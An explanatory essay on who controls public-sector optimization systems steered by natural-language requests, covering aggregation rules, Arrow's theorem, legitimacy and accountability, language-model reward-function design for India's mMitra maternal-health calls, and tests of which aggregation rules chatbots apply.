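# Who gets to steer public-sector optimization systems through natural-language input

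## What it means to steer a public optimization system in words

An optimization system is software that compares possible ways of using a limited resource and picks the one that scores best on a formula. Public bodies use such systems to decide which patients get a phone call, where clinics go and when schools open. Changing the formula used to take a programmer or an analyst. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now translate an ordinary sentence into that change, so in principle a health worker or a resident with no technical training can make it by typing a request. Someone then has to decide whose requests count and what happens when requests conflict.

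### The parts of an optimization system

For example, a town might have one snowplough and two streets to clear before morning. Hospital Road takes 20 minutes and School Lane takes 30. The plough can start with either.

The software needs an objective function, the formula whose value it tries to make as large or as small as possible. Here that could be total waiting time, the minutes until Hospital Road is clear plus the minutes until School Lane is clear. Starting with Hospital Road gives 20 + 50 = 70 minutes, while starting with School Lane gives 30 + 50 = 80, so the software minimizes the total by sending the plough to Hospital Road first.

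A weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts against another. Suppose the town decides that a minute's wait on School Lane counts double. Clearing Hospital Road first now gives a weighted total of 20 + 100 = 120, while clearing School Lane first gives 60 + 50 = 110, so the plough now goes to School Lane first. The order switches at a weight of 1.5, and raising the weight to anything less than that doesn't change the plough's route.

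A constraint is a condition that every allowed plan must meet, for example that the driver stops after eight hours. Unlike a weight, it can't be traded off against other goals, and a plan that breaks it is rejected however well it scores. The last part is the solver, the program that searches for the best plan. A person can check both orders of two streets by hand, but twenty streets have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so solvers use mathematical shortcuts to avoid trying them all. The solver works equally well with a weight of 1 or 2, which means any political choices are in the formula and the constraints.

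### Four points of control

Suppose a resident now types, "Please look after the children who walk to school," and a language model rewrites the formula in response. This is natural-language steering. The model might set the weight on School Lane to 1.2, which changes nothing, or to 2, which sends the plough there first. It might instead add a constraint that School Lane must be clear by eight o'clock. All three are fair readings of the sentence, but the resident did not choose among them.

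Before anyone steers the system in words, someone has decided whose words reach it. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 publications on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. The project owners often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder (a person or group affected by a decision or responsible for it) and what role each one played. Some projects used stand-ins, such as one on educational software that asked teachers to think as if they were the children.

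The translation step turns words into goals, weights or constraints. Polling people about their values does not give them control of this step. Delgado and colleagues relay an objection from participatory design, a tradition in which users help design the technology. The objection is that researchers keep the power to turn broad values into concrete design decisions. When a language model does the translation, part of that power shifts to the model and to whoever wrote its instructions.

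When requests conflict, the system also needs an aggregation rule to combine the preferences of several people or groups into one choice. A responsible body, such as the town council, then has to adopt or reject the plan. Adoption includes deciding what was open to discussion. Public-sector interviewees told Delgado and colleagues about laws that required agencies to use AI risk-assessment tools. Stakeholders in those cases could discuss how the agency would use the tool, but not whether it should.

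Different people can control these four points. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that turns written requests into reward functions, which are objective functions for decisions made over time. A language model writes the candidate functions, and a separate component chooses among them by an explicit rule that the user picks. But the "voters" are the clauses of one user's request, so "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries" counts as two voters. The beneficiaries themselves have no vote. The design could take requests from several users, but Verma and colleagues leave that to future work.

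### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose two plans are left. Option X scores 9 for group A and 2 for group B. Option Y scores 5 for each.

The utilitarian rule adds the scores and picks X, by 11 to 10. The Nash rule multiplies them and picks Y, by 25 to 18. The egalitarian rule compares only the lowest score in each plan and also picks Y, by 5 to 2.

Both plans lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where any improvement for one party would make another worse off. A plan scoring 4 and 4 would be off the frontier because Y is better for both groups, and all three rules would reject it. Among the plans on the frontier, the choice of rule determines which group accepts a worse outcome so that the other can do better.

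Verma and colleagues define the three rules using a single formula, the generalized mean, which for two scores is ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ) / 2)^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, which ranks options the same way as the sum. As p falls to 0 it approaches the square root of the product, and as p approaches negative infinity it approaches the minimum. The winner between X and Y changes at a p of about 0.6. An official could set p anywhere on this scale, and few residents would recognise the number as a policy choice.

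The example also gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their size. If group B has twice as many people as group A and the town therefore doubles B's weight, the sums become 13 for X and 15 for Y, and the utilitarian rule picks Y as well. Where clauses act as voters, a user can produce the same sums by stating group B's wish twice in different words, if the system counts both clauses.

All of this assumes that a score of 5 for group A is comparable to a score of 5 for group B. The table keeps group B's situation the same and changes only the scale used to record its scores.

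| Group B's scores | X (A, B) | Y (A, B) | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | X (11 to 10) | Y (25 to 18) | Y (5 to 2) |
| Three times as large | 9, 6 | 5, 15 | Y (20 to 15) | Y (75 to 54) | X (6 to 5) |
| Four points higher | 9, 6 | 5, 9 | X (15 to 14) | X (54 to 45) | X (6 to 5) |

Shifting group B's scores doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but stretching them can. The sum therefore requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls unit comparisons, which compare how much one person gains with how much another loses. Either change can alter which option has the highest minimum, so that rule requires level comparisons, which establish who is worse off than whom. Stretching doesn't change which option has the highest product, but shifting can, so the product requires a meaningful zero point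 for each group.

Verma and colleagues deal with scale by dividing each clause's gain by its score under the default plan, so the system compares percentage changes. This convention is reasonable, but it gives a 10 percent gain the same weight whether a group started low or high, even though the gain is larger in absolute terms for the group that started high. Someone has to choose such a convention before any aggregation rule can run.

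### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One way to avoid comparing scores is to ask people only for rankings. Trouble with that approach has been known since the Marquis de Condorcet's essay on majority decisions of 1785. Let three residents rank three streets for the plough:

1. hospital, school, market
2. school, market, hospital
3. market, hospital, school

Two of the three rank the hospital above the school, two rank the school above the market, and two rank the market above the hospital. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which no street comes first.

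The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. Arrow began with conditions that a method for combining rankings might reasonably meet. Michael Morreau gives them in their now standard form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of rankings that people might hold.
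- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

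Arrow's theorem states that with more than two options, and at least two people, no method meets all five.

Under the theorem, no vendor can supply a public optimization system that takes residents' rankings of three or more plans and always returns a group ranking that meets the five conditions. Using a more capable language model to turn those rankings into a group ranking does not change this, because the theorem covers that method too.

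The theorem does not rule out choosing between X and Y, because there are only two options and the three rules use scores. Arrow had excluded scores because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) showed that allowing scores does not remove the impossibility if each person's scores have their own private scale, but does if scores are comparable between people. A rule can then choose the option with the highest sum or the highest minimum. The second is a version of the principle that John Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though Rawls applied it to primary goods such as income and wealth rather than to welfare. The rules in the example therefore avoid Arrow's result by assuming that scores are comparable between people, an assumption the table calls into question.

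If the options fall along one line, such as how much to spend on ploughing, and each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people still gives a consistent ranking. Duncan Black proved this in 1948. The winner is the middle voter's favourite option. Many public choices have more than one dimension, however, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

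People can also give grades, such as "good" or "poor", and the system can rank options by their middle grade. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the approach, insist that voters must share a common language of grades. Morreau has shown that when people differ widely in what they think deserves a "good", a closely related impossibility result applies. This matters for steering in words because "urgent" and "important" work like grades. One resident may call "urgent" what another would ask for "when you have time", so a language model that gives every "urgent" the same weight relies on a common language that may not exist.

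### Legitimacy, accountability and capture

A town can pick a sound rule and people may still not accept the plan. A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it, even when they lose. Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, explains that governments need legitimacy because they impose things people do not want, and threats and rewards alone are a wasteful way to secure compliance. Larger sacrifices need more justification, so moving a patient down a waiting list requires much more than making a street wait another half hour for the plough.

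Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf introduced the first two in 1970. Input legitimacy depends on who took part, and output legitimacy on how good the results are. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between was effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Strong input legitimacy can make up for weak output legitimacy, and vice versa. Schmidt argues that a good process makes up for neither poor results nor limited participation, but that an incompetent or biased one damages both input and output legitimacy.

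Schmidt wrote about the European Union, but the asymmetry also applies to public optimization systems. The translation step and the aggregation rule are part of throughput. A town could survey every household and clear its streets faster than ever, yet still lose its residents' trust if they learned that the language model had skipped requests with spelling mistakes.

The most usable definition of accountability comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. An actor, either a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can include a veto or public embarrassment as well as fines.

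Under Bovens's definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because it does not oblige any particular forum to examine what an agency publishes. Consultation and participation do not qualify either, because they come before a decision and accountability comes after it. So publishing every request and weight does not make a town accountable for the plan. It would be accountable if, for example, a council committee could summon the head of the roads department, ask why School Lane got a weight of 2, and overturn the plan. The department head could not simply answer that the model chose the weight, because a language model cannot face consequences in the department's place.

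Capture is the hardest of the three terms to apply. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, write about agencies that supervise an industry. Their definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces, requires that regulation repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public interest, and that the industry intentionally causes this. Steering in words needs a wider term. Capture by articulate groups is influence that a group gains through skill, time or resources for expressing demands, beyond what its numbers or needs would justify, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a residents' association with a retired lawyer among its members may write clearer requests than the tenants across the road.

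Calling that capture requires a benchmark for what a group's numbers or needs would justify. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that "the public interest" is hard to define and suggests looking to statutes that have passed the legislature and survived the courts. A town might use its published winter road policy as the benchmark.

A claim of capture also requires evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission regulating the railroads would come to share their view. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. Similarly, finding that wealthier residents write longer requests would make capture plausible, but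 proving it would require evidence that the longer requests changed the weights and that the resulting plan departed from the benchmark in those residents' favour.

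## Maternal health calls in India: turning a written request into a reward function

In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues tested the system on data from mMitra, a telephone service that the non-profit ARMMAN runs for pregnant women and new mothers in India. Each woman gets automated voice messages of one or two minutes, with health advice for her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age. About 90 percent of these women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). Many stop listening, and roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but they can reach only a small fraction each week.

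ARMMAN is not a government body, but India's health ministry invited it in 2018 to run Kilkari, a much larger government maternal messaging service. ARMMAN tries out changes in mMitra before bringing them to Kilkari, so a method for choosing whom to call could reach Kilkari the same way.

### Ranking mothers for a call

From April 2022, a program named SAHELI selected which women the health workers phoned. It used a restless multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler must choose which of many arms to pull. In SAHELI, each mother is an arm and a phone call is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because a mother's listening can change even when nobody calls her.

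Every week the model classes each mother as engaged or not engaged. She is engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week. The model also gives each mother four probabilities of being engaged the next week, one for each combination of her current state and whether she gets a call. SAHELI estimated these from registration details such as age, income and education, and from past listening records. The workers can make only a limited number of calls. The reward function gives 1 for each mother who is engaged and 0 for each who is not.

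Finding the exact best plan for thousands of mothers would take too much computation, so SAHELI used a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. A mother's Whittle index is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. A higher index means a call is more valuable, so the workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

The table shows the idea with three invented mothers. It looks only one week ahead, whereas the real index also counts later weeks.

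| Mother | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Gain from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Bina | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chitra | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If there is time for only one call, Bina gets it. Chitra is the most likely to stop listening, but a call would hardly change that. The default reward function therefore favours the mothers whom a call helps most, who may not be the ones most at risk. If Chitra has a low income and the reward for a low-income mother's listening rises from 1 to 7, her gain becomes 0.35 and she gets the call. Multiplying a mother's reward also multiplies her full index by the same factor, so whoever writes the reward function can move any group up or down the list.

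SAHELI did well in field trials with its default reward function. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, its ranking reduced the loss of engagement by 32 percent compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by 5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Interviewers later asked 1,554 women about their health after delivery. Women whom SAHELI had selected for calls were more likely to be taking calcium than similar women who had received no calls. Verma and colleagues also count a difference in the use of iron tablets as significant, although its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

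By the time the project ended in summer 2025, more than 350,000 mothers had benefited from SAHELI. The 2026 account mentions steering the system through language only as follow-up research, and the papers on steering report tests in simulation, with no live calls.

### From a sentence to code

Priorities change. ARMMAN may want to favour a disadvantaged group when it enters a new region, and with a fixed reward function somebody has to redesign the formula by hand. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, proposed letting a language model do it. Their Decision-Language Model works in a loop:

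1. A user types a request, for example to favour the oldest mothers. The program adds a list of the features on record for each mother and instructions for writing the code.
2. The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, writes several candidate reward functions.
3. For each candidate, the program works out a calling plan and simulates how the mothers would respond.
4. It then reports how much of the total engagement came from each age, income and education group.
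5. The language model reads these reports and picks the candidate that best fits the request. The winner goes into the instructions for the next round as an example.

Behari and colleagues ran two rounds with two candidates each. They call the fifth step "reflection". No independent score measures how well a reward function fits a written request, so the language model has to judge the fit from the group reports.

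The request to favour the oldest mothers can be translated into more than one reward function. In the functions below, *s* is 1 for an engaged mother and 0 otherwise, and "oldest" is 1 for mothers in the oldest group and 0 for the rest.

| Author of the function | Function | Value of an engaged mother, oldest group to others |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.1*s* + 2*s* × oldest | 21 to 1 |
| Language model, without reflection | 0.6*s* + 0.4*s* × oldest | 1.7 to 1 |
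| Language model, with reflection | *s* + 0.2*s* × oldest | 1.2 to 1 |

All three functions favour the oldest mothers. Under the researchers' function, an older mother outranks a younger one unless a call would help the younger one more than 21 times as much. At a ratio of 1.2 to 1, age matters little unless a call would help both mothers about equally. Reflection moved the ratio further from the researchers' version in this example, and the request gives no basis for deciding which ratio is right.

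Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests on a simulation they built from the records of 7,668 mothers. On their scale, 0 is the result of calling mothers at random and 1 is the result of planning with the researchers' own reward function for the request. The Decision-Language Model averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without reflection, and the old default function averaged 0.57. Language can therefore steer the calls in roughly the intended direction. But the scale measures agreement with the researchers' own reading of each request, so a plan could score 1 and still be wrong for a health worker who meant something else by the same words.

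Vague requests did worse on this count. For a request labelled "Technically Challenged", the researchers' function favoured women who use a husband's or family member's phone. In the published example, the language model's first function favoured women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or preferred evening calls. After reflection, its function favoured women who used a husband's phone and had registered through certain organisations, which left out women with a family phone. Across all runs of this request, only about 6 percent of the features in the language model's final functions matched the researchers'. Behari and colleagues conclude that such cases may need more human feedback.

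A language model can turn a clear request into the wrong reward function too. An appendix to *Balancing Act* shows the model's answer to "Focus on the young mothers by age" as `state * agent_feats[7]`. In the accompanying list, feature 7 marks women who completed sixth to ninth grade, while feature 0 marks the youngest age group. The code is valid, so someone reading it would notice the mistake only by checking the number against the list. It also gives a reward of zero to everyone without that level of schooling, so they would get a call only when calls would help nobody else in the favoured group. The simulation reports could expose such a mistake if whoever reads them looks at age as well as the code.

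Other translations add groups that the request did not mention. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller language model trained to write reward functions directly, without the slow loop of simulations. Given the request "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", a version with standard training also added terms for women with little education and women with low incomes. A version trained with a more cautious method dropped the income term but kept the education term. Low education can be an indirect sign of youth, but the term would also favour middle-aged women who left school early. Human judgements were too expensive to collect for all 190 requests, so Kim and colleagues had another language model decide which functions fitted best.

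The list of features limits what anyone can ask for. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, and Behari and colleagues left out pregnancy history. *Balancing Act* uses only age, income and education, although its introduction gives the example of older women who have trouble getting transport to a clinic. If a health worker asks for priority for women with a difficult previous birth, the language model has to ignore the request or find a substitute, such as age. The people who decide what goes into the database therefore help determine which groups can get priority.

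*PRIORITY2REWARD*, which Verma, Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated at a 2025 conference, presents a dashboard where a health worker types a preference and sees charts of how calls and engagement would shift between groups, compared with the default. A worker who asked to prioritize young mothers could see that the calls would instead go to women with a certain level of schooling. The mothers have no way to enter their own preferences. The dashboard uses the Decision-Language Model, so a language model still chooses between the candidate reward functions.

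### An adjudicator outside the language model

That choice becomes harder when a request names two groups. Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model picked reward functions from very different parts of the Pareto frontier, sometimes strongly favouring one group for no stated reason. It also often picked functions that were not on the frontier.

Their Social Choice Language Model keeps the first part of the loop, with four candidates in each of five rounds, and pools all 20. A separate component, the adjudicator, then scores each candidate on each clause of the request and makes the final choice by applying the aggregation rule the user picked.

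To score candidate reward functions on the clause "prioritize low-income mothers", the language model first writes a reward function for that clause alone. The adjudicator then simulates each candidate's calling plan and compares its reward under that function with the default plan's, as a percentage change. In a version that needs less computation, the language model instead grades, from 1 to 5, how well each candidate fits the clause.

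A supervisor could therefore inspect the final choice by looking up the scores, seeing which rule was in force and checking that the right candidate won. With the Decision-Language Model, the supervisor would have only the statement that a certain function was best. The language model still has a good deal of influence, though, because it writes both the 20 candidates and the functions used to score them. If none of the candidates is good for older mothers, no rule can select a good one. If it uses a level of schooling to represent "young" in both the candidates and the scoring functions, the adjudicator will give a high score to the wrong plan.

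Verma and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores do limited damage. Suppose that every estimated score lies between 0.9 times the true score and the true score divided by 0.9. The winner's true combined score is then at least 0.9 times its estimated one. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, which is at least 0.9 times that candidate's true score. The winner therefore achieves at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the best possible result. In general, the loss is at most 1 − α² of the best possible result, where α is 0.9 in this example. However, a misread clause can push α close to 0, and the bound then allows almost any loss.

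The proof also assumes positive scores, but a percentage change is negative when a clause does worse than under the default plan. This matters a lot for the Nash rule because two losses of 10 percent have the same product as two gains of 10 percent. Using ratios to the default, such as 0.9 and 1.1, would avoid the problem.

### What the simulations found

Each simulated population had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The mothers' features, and their listening behaviour without calls, came from ARMMAN's records. Too few women in the data had received a call to estimate its effect reliably, so Verma and colleagues generated the effects under three assumptions about which groups benefit most. They created five populations for each assumption, 15 in all, and ran 12 requests on each one. Each request named two groups, such as older mothers and mothers with low incomes. A later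 system, *VORTEX* (2025), used a simulated ARMMAN-style population of 800 mothers with 400 calls a round.

To measure success, they compared each named group's engagement with its engagement under the default plan. The table gives the sum of the two percentage changes, with the smaller change in brackets, averaged over all 180 runs. The columns differ in how many levels of a feature count as "low" or "high".

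| How the function was chosen | Most extreme level only | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2 (−5.3) | −0.5 (−6.5) | −8.7 (−7.7) |
| Adjudicator, utilitarian rule | 21.5 (2.2) | 10.6 (−1.2) | −3.4 (−4.4) |
| Adjudicator, egalitarian rule | 11.5 (2.1) | 7.9 (0.3) | −0.4 (−2.0) |

The adjudicator beat the older model in every column, mostly because of the simulated scores. When the language model graded the candidates from 1 to 5 instead, the utilitarian rule's result for the most extreme level fell to 8.7 (−6.5), and the group that did worse lost more than under the older model.

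Verma and colleagues use the first column for their main results and describe the trends in the other two as very similar. The adjudicator does stay ahead, but the gains shrink and then turn into losses. The named groups gain on average if "low income" means the bottom bracket, but if it means the bottom three of seven, they would have been better off without the request. A health worker who types "low income" may well mean the wider group.

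In the first column, the group that gains less gained 2.1 percent under the egalitarian rule and 2.2 percent under the utilitarian rule, and the summed gain was only about half as large under the egalitarian rule. This is surprising because one would expect the egalitarian rule to do more for that group, as it did under the two wider readings. Part of the explanation may be that the rule maximizes the smallest of the adjudicator's own scores, which depend on functions the language model wrote, while the table measures something else.

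Favouring one group can also change outcomes for people the request did not mention. In one example, a request to prioritize mothers with low incomes reduced engagement among highly educated mothers. Verma and colleagues therefore ran a test in which they added clauses to the requests to keep the other features unchanged. For a request about age and income, for instance, they added a clause against changing the distribution of engagement across education levels. This test covered the 12 two-group requests and 6 single-group requests, so its gains are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

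They measured side effects with the earth mover's distance, which treats a distribution as piles of earth and multiplies the amount that has to move by how far it has to move. Suppose women with low, middle and high education account for 30, 40 and 30 percent of engagement, and a new plan changes these shares to 40, 40 and 20. Ten percent of the total has moved two levels, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if each level counts as one step.

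| Method | Summed gain of named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Decision-Language Model, with added clauses | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with added clauses | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Asking the Decision-Language Model to avoid side effects eliminated the gain and barely reduced the shift. With the adjudicator, the same request cut the shift by about two thirds. The way the adjudicator scores the added clauses probably helped. It gives the worst candidate on side effects a 0 and the best a 1, however small the difference between them, but it counts a 20 percent gain for a prioritized group as 0.2. When these scores are summed, side effects can easily outweigh the group the user asked to prioritize, and a user who never sees the scales would not know that they act as weights.

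The summed gain unexpectedly rose from 13.1 to 15.4 percent when the adjudicator had more goals to satisfy. If its scores matched the measure of success exactly, adding goals could not improve the result from the same pool of candidates. Both figures have standard errors of about 0.9 points, so chance could explain the increase. The large fall in the shift is much harder to explain by chance.

Steering calls toward the named groups reduced total engagement across all mothers. Without extra clauses in the request, it fell by 6.2 percent under the Decision-Language Model and by 5.4 percent under the adjudicator. Adding a clause for high total engagement reduced the adjudicator's loss to 3.9 percent, but the named groups' summed gain also fell, from 13.1 to 8.9 percent. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much more a poor mother's listening should count, which can't be determined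 from the simulation.

### When clauses count as votes

Because the adjudicator treats clauses as voters, the number of votes a group gets depends on how the user writes.

Suppose a request has one clause for group A and one for group B, and the system must choose between reward functions R1 and R2. The scores below are invented and do not come from Verma and colleagues' experiments. In the second row, the writer states group B's wish in two clauses, such as "prioritize mothers with low incomes" and "focus on mothers who earn little".

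| Clauses | R1 scores | R2 scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10, 4 | 5, 7 | R1 (14 to 12) | R1 (40 to 35) | R2 (5 to 4) |
| A, B, B again | 10, 4, 4 | 5, 7, 7 | R2 (19 to 18) | R2 (245 to 160) | R2 (5 to 4) |
| A, B, extreme clause | 10, 4, 3 | 5, 7, 1 | R1 (17 to 13) | R1 (120 to 35) | R1 (3 to 1) |

The repetition adds no information about anyone's needs, but it acts like a weight of 2 on group B and changes the winner under both the sum and the product. With these scores, the sum switches to R2 once the weight passes about 1.67, while the product (the Nash rule) switches at about 1.24, so the Nash result is easier to change.

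The minimum rule picks R2 in both cases, because repeating a clause does not change the lowest score. However, a single new clause can change the rule's choice. In the third row, the writer adds a clause on which R2 scores only 1, perhaps a demand to put the youngest mothers first. The rule then picks R1, and group B cannot reverse that by repeating its own clause.

This can happen without anyone gaming the system. Someone who writes easily may break a wish into several parts just to be clear, while someone less fluent puts it in one short sentence. Articulate groups could begin to capture the system this way. The experiments don't show how often that would happen, since every two-group request named two different features. Verma and colleagues mention that users could attach an importance score to each clause. A user could then give two clauses that repeat the same wish half the usual weight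 each, but only if they noticed the repetition.

Counting the clauses in a request takes judgement. "Prioritize low-income and older mothers" could mean women who are both, or two groups. Verma and colleagues show that the two readings lead to different code. Multiplying the features rewards only women who have both, while adding them rewards women who have either and counts those with both double. There is one voter on the first reading and two on the second, so someone or something has to choose a reading before the aggregation rule can be applied.

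When only one health worker writes requests, these questions are mostly about how well the system serves that worker, but they become political when several people write. Verma and colleagues call extending the system to several writers easy, and the programming probably is. Suppose one health worker writes a single clause for young mothers and a colleague writes four for mothers with low incomes. If the system pools the clauses, the second worker gets four votes and the first gets one. Averaging each worker's clauses before combining them would remove the advantage of repetition. In the earlier example, group B's two scores of 7 would average to 7, and the sum would pick R1 again. But a worker responsible for 50 mothers would then have as much say as one responsible for 5,000. Weighting workers by the number of mothers they look after would fix that, but the workers would still be speaking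 for the mothers.

The papers are less specific about who would answer for a bad plan. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to watch the simulated results and step in when a plan looks wrong, but this check happens before the calls go out, and accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards. ARMMAN's ethics committee approved the use of the data for research, but none of the designs makes the committee or any other body responsible for reviewing the weights once calls begin.

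Every woman still gets the automated messages whatever her ranking, and she can request a call for free by ringing a number and hanging up. Behari and colleagues also intend their system only for calls beyond the existing service. A mother who moves down the list can therefore still reach a health worker, but she cannot find out that someone's written request moved her there, or object to it.

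## A test of which aggregation rule language models choose

The user of the Social Choice Language Model picks an aggregation rule before the system combines people's preferences. An ordinary chatbot has no such step, so two people can each say what they want and get a joint recommendation even though nobody has decided how to weigh one person against the other. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus do in that situation.

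### Two users and five options

In each test case, two users rate five options and need one joint choice. The table shows one of Du's cases. Du compared only the sum and the minimum, and the last row adds the product, which the Nash rule uses.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |
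| Product | 0 | 8 | 9 | **16** | 4 |

D is at least as good as A, B and E for both users, so the choice is between C and D. C has the higher sum because User 2 likes it so much, but D has the higher minimum because User 1 would get almost nothing from C.

Du built 1,000 such profiles from random whole numbers between 0 and 10, and another 1,000 from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, by pairing people who had rated the same five films. In each set, the sum and the minimum gave different winners in 600 profiles. The other 400 were controls. In half of them the two users shared a favourite, and in the rest they had different favourites but both rules gave the same winner.

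Every model saw every profile with three different instructions:

- Rule unstated: the user asks for a joint recommendation and says nothing about how to combine the ratings.
- Users keep the choice: the model should not decide how to trade the users' preferences off, and should consult the user if reasonable approaches lead to different options.
- Model chooses: the model may pick any reasonable way of combining the ratings, and should briefly explain it.

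The test produced 18,000 responses. When no rule was stated, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 percent of the conflict cases. When the users kept the choice, the models did this in one of 3,600 responses. In the others, they almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked which one to use. When the instruction left the choice to the model, all three models recommended one option every time.

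A single sentence in the prompt can therefore stop a model from settling the conflict. It can also stop the model from making a recommendation when both rules agree. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in every case with a shared favourite, but in only 1 percent of the cases where the favourites differed and both rules agreed. Claude made one in 65 percent of those cases and Qwen in 20 percent.

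The Nash rule would not have changed the answer in those cases. If two users' ratings sum to *s* and the lower one is *m*, their product is *m*(*s* − *m*). It rises with *s*, and also with *m*, because *m* is never more than half of *s*. An option with the highest sum and the highest minimum therefore has the highest product. Another rule, such as one based on rankings, might pick a different option, but an office with thousands of cases would probably not want to answer a question about each one.

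### Which rule the choices matched

The next table gives the percentage of recommendations in conflict cases that matched the sum rule. Nearly all the others matched the minimum rule.

| Model | Random ratings, rule unstated | Random ratings, model chooses | Film ratings, rule unstated | Film ratings, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
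| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

None of the models has one default rule. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost purely utilitarian on random ratings, but on film ratings it splits almost evenly. An instruction letting the models choose the rule moved Claude and Qwen towards the sum in both sets. It moved GPT-5.6 Sol away from the sum on random ratings and made no reliable difference on film ratings. The instruction also asked for an explanation, so either part could have caused these shifts.

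The models can apply both rules. When Du named the rule to use in 250 of the random conflict cases, all 1,500 answers were correct. When the prompt did not state a rule, sending it again changed the chosen option in 8 percent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 percent for Qwen and 20 percent for Claude. Presenting the same numbers as a choice of restaurant or trip changed the choice in 14 to 24 percent of cases.

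A match with a rule doesn't prove that the model used it. In the case above, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D when the choice was theirs, but D is also the Nash winner. Claude's explanation referred to the minimum, but such explanations may be unreliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had older models, including GPT-5, make simplified medical diagnoses. They estimated from the decisions how much more weight each model gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm, and also asked each model to state its own figure. The stated figures correctly predicted 24 to 58 percent of the models' decisions, compared with 61 to 82 percent for the estimates, which had the advantage of being fitted to those same decisions.

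Other tests also find that defaults depend on the setting. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from that year assign tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability, which answered factual and mathematical questions. Most of the 20 favoured total output over equality. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, they scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82. Threats or temptations in the prompt could push them towards more equal shares.

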